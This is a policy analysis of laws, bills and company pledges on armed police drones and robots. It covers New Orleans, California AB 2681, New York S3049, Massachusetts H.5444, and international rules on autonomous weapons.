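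Three days later the city council voted four to three to spend $250,000 expanding the drone programme in the French Quarter. Police told the council that the drones would not carry weapons. According to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, a local group called Eye on Surveillance noticed the new wording and began phoning council members. By 1 July the police had published another version of the policy, which bans all weapons and hazardous materials.

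The department says the June text was an early draft and that it will not arm its drones. That may be true, since nothing suggests it had bought or tested a weapon. But the police had published the document on their website, and its first page has a revision date and does not describe it as a draft. The council members who voted on 24 June could have read an official page that contradicted what the police had told them.

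Another paragraph of the June manual would have weakened even an absolute ban, because it let officers depart from any procedure in an emergency, or with the approval of the captain in charge, as long as somebody recorded the reason within 24 hours. Many police manuals need some flexibility, for example to let a pilot fly closer to a burning building than the rules allow. But a ban on weapons should say that no one can waive it, because officers will want to waive it in emergencies.

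The New Orleans council later voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*. Civil liberties groups also wanted penalties for breaking the rules. In St. Louis, which was preparing its own drones in November, KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026) described a draft policy that bans weapons. The city's Board of Police Commissioners was due to vote on it, which at least puts the decision outside the department.

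Since 2018, federal law has prohibited anyone from flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon" without the FAA's authorisation. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the EFF, told 404 Media that he did not see how arming police drones could be legal. But the law defines a dangerous weapon as one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so police could argue that pepper spray does not count. The FAA can also make exceptions, as it has done for police who want to fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight. The law does not apply to ground robots.

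### Bans and bills compared

Some laws already protect Americans from armed police machines. Besides the federal rule and San Francisco's ordinance, a Virginia statute forbids state and local police to deploy weaponised drones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that no such laws exist. But the existing laws leave large gaps, and legislators have struggled to pass broader bills.

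In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating a robotic device equipped with a weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill made no exception for police, according to Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. Newsom supported some restrictions on drones but wrote that when armed suspects barricade themselves in, police sometimes use remotely operated robots to "deploy less-lethal force to drive these suspects into ...".

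Newsom's example is reasonable, because a robot that releases pepper spray into a room may end a standoff without anyone firing a gun. But it supports an exception only for less-lethal force by a remotely operated robot against an armed and barricaded person. The veto also left California without a statewide ban on robots that kill or weapons that choose their own targets, and the example doesn't justify allowing either.

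New York's S3049 goes further than AB 2681 in some ways. *Senate Bill S3049* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a robot as anything artificial that senses, processes and acts, whether autonomously or under a person's remote control, which includes drones. It defines a weapon as a device designed to cause physical injury, including nonlethal injury. Police agencies could not authorise the use of an armed robot or threaten people with one. They also could not use an unarmed robot in any way that might cause injury, which would cover driving a heavy machine into somebody.

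The bill's definition of surveillance is too broad, however. It would prohibit police from using robots for "any observation or monitoring of civilians". Police could not send a robot with a camera into a building to find out whether a gunman had hostages, or use a drone to look for a lost child. Many people who would support a ban on armed robots would oppose this bill for that reason. The bill also sets no penalty for violations. Its sponsors introduced it in January 2025, after earlier versions in the two previous sessions, and it went to the Senate's Codes Committee.

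A narrower New York City bill from council member Jennifer Gutierrez would bar the police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone. The bill does not apply to drones, CBS News reports. The police department's own policy already bans arming robots, so the bill would mainly stop a future commissioner from changing that policy unilaterally. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended an earlier New York City bill to governments around the world.

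Massachusetts's proposed Responsible Robotics Act, H.5444, has the strongest enforcement provisions. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it would ban making, selling or using robots equipped with weapons, and using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Violations would be crimes, and people who were harmed could sue for damages or a court order. Among the other rules, only San Francisco's annual review comes close. It lets the board decline to renew the policy but gives injured people no remedy.

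The Massachusetts bill exempts federal defence work and the National Guard, and would let the state attorney general issue waivers for research. Police could use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies that involve an imminent threat. If the emergency exception covers armed robots, as its place among the exceptions to the bans suggests, police in Boston could use an armed robot as police in Dallas did. Police would need a warrant where the constitution requires one and would have to report regularly on how they use robots. The ACLU of Massachusetts supported an earlier version that required a warrant before a robot entered private property, except in emergencies.

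The House passed the bill by 155 votes to one. In June 2026 it was before the Senate's Ways and Means Committee and still needed approval from the Senate and the governor. The formal session was due to end on 31 July.

| Rule | Machines covered | Less-lethal weapons | Autonomous weapons | Exceptions for police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ordinance, in force since 2023 | Ground robots | Not banned | Not mentioned | None for deadly force |
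| New Orleans manual, July 2026 | Drones | Banned | Banned, because drones may carry no weapon | None in the weapons rule |
| California AB 2681, vetoed in 2024 | Robots and drones | Banned | Probably banned | None |
| New York S3049, a bill | Robots, defined broadly enough to include drones | Banned | Banned | None |
| Massachusetts H.5444, a bill | Robots, and probably drones | Probably banned | Probably banned | Bomb disposal and emergencies |

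In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), the EFF calls for a ban that covers drones as well as robots, and less-lethal weapons as well as deadly ones. It also says that cities should not buy weaponised machines, and that police should not be able to cause harm with machines they bought for other purposes. San Francisco's ordinance does not fully meet any of these criteria. S3049 meets all of them except the ban on buying weaponised machines.

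The rule on machines bought for other purposes matters most in practice. The Dallas robot was a bomb-disposal machine, so a ban on buying armed robots would not have affected it. The rule on less-lethal weapons is harder to justify in every case, because of situations like Newsom's. A legislature could allow that use but require a senior officer to approve it each time and publish a report afterwards. The EFF would reply that police call these weapons less-lethal because they sometimes kill, and that an exception for them gives departments a reason to own armed robots.

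### What the manufacturers promise

Where no law covers armed police robots, a department's options depend partly on what companies will sell. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes a four-legged robot that some police forces use, and several other companies pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their products. According to the ACLU of Florida, Boston Dynamics says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms one of its robots. That threat might deter a department planning to arm its robots, but officers who improvise a weapon during a standoff, as in Dallas, would have used it before the company found out.

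Another company, Ghost Robotics, has built a rifle-carrying robot dog to sell to the military. One manufacturer's pledge does not bind its competitors, so a police department that wants an armed robot can look for another supplier. This may explain why Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the Massachusetts bill, which would hold every company to the same rule.

A company's internal checks can be weak, as they were at Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon. In 2022 its ethics board, a panel of outside advisers with no power to stop the company, voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such a drone to stop school shooters. Nine board members resigned publicly, which was the only way they could influence the decision, and Axon paused the project.

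Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has revived the idea and planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The EFF reports that the drones are designed to distract a gunman, crash into him and spray him with irritants. A drone that stops a gunman before police arrive could save lives, and an unarmed teacher has few better options. But the public demonstrations have used stationary mannequins, so they don't show how the drones would perform against a gunman who shoots back or runs among fleeing children. A false gun alert like the one in Baltimore County could also send a drone at an unarmed student.

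Skydio, which supplies drones to New Orleans and many other American police departments, has changed its position on armed drones. In 2020 it promised not to put weapons on its drones and to oppose "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". In a podcast interview in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong when it led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. He thought the people who risk their lives should decide how to use the equipment.

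Bry was talking about the military, and he did not withdraw Skydio's opposition to autonomous weapons in the remarks that 404 Media and the EFF quote. The EFF nevertheless expects Skydio to place no restrictions on police customers either. Bry did not say that, although his reasoning would apply equally to police. He has a point that a drone company should not decide what force a government may use. In a democracy, legislators should decide that, as the EFF also believes. Until they do, one supplier's change of policy can remove the main obstacle to arming drones in hundreds of cities.

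### International rules and weapons that choose their targets

The international standard on police force, the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, dates from 1990 and predates armed robots. It allows officers to use firearms with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers should first identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless that would put someone at undue risk. The principles also call on governments to evaluate less-lethal weapons carefully to minimise the danger to bystanders. The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a police force for breaking them, but courts and human rights bodies use them to interpret the right to life.

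A remotely operated robot can meet this standard, because it can carry a loudspeaker to warn the person and its operator can decide whether any alternative remains. But the operator is not in danger, which makes it harder to show that force was "unavoidable" or to claim self-defence.

An autonomous weapon would have to make that judgement itself. It would need to recognise a gun and tell whether the person holding it was about to shoot, was surrendering or was a shopkeeper defending his customers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in its 2018 general comment on the right to life that countries should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, unless they have established that such use respects the right to life. This applies in war and in peace, and so covers policing. The United States and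 the United Kingdom are both parties to the treaty, but the committee's comments do not bind them.

The committee did not call for an absolute ban. But test results cannot justify killing a particular person, just as they cannot justify an arrest, even if a future system might recognise an attacker more accurately than a frightened officer can and so kill fewer innocent people. An officer who had only switched the weapon on could not give the reasons that personal accountability requires.

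Governments have spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts some weapons in war. Autonomous weapons were the main subject of the convention's meeting in November 2026. An agreement under the convention would not govern ordinary policing, because the convention applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. It could still affect police indirectly, for instance if manufacturers stopped making the weapons.

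A treaty can also ban a weapon in war but let police use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits soldiers from using tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against crowds at home. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, so countries that want to keep them out of policing need domestic laws. S3049, whose definition includes robots that computers operate autonomously, would apply to New York's police whatever governments agreed about war.
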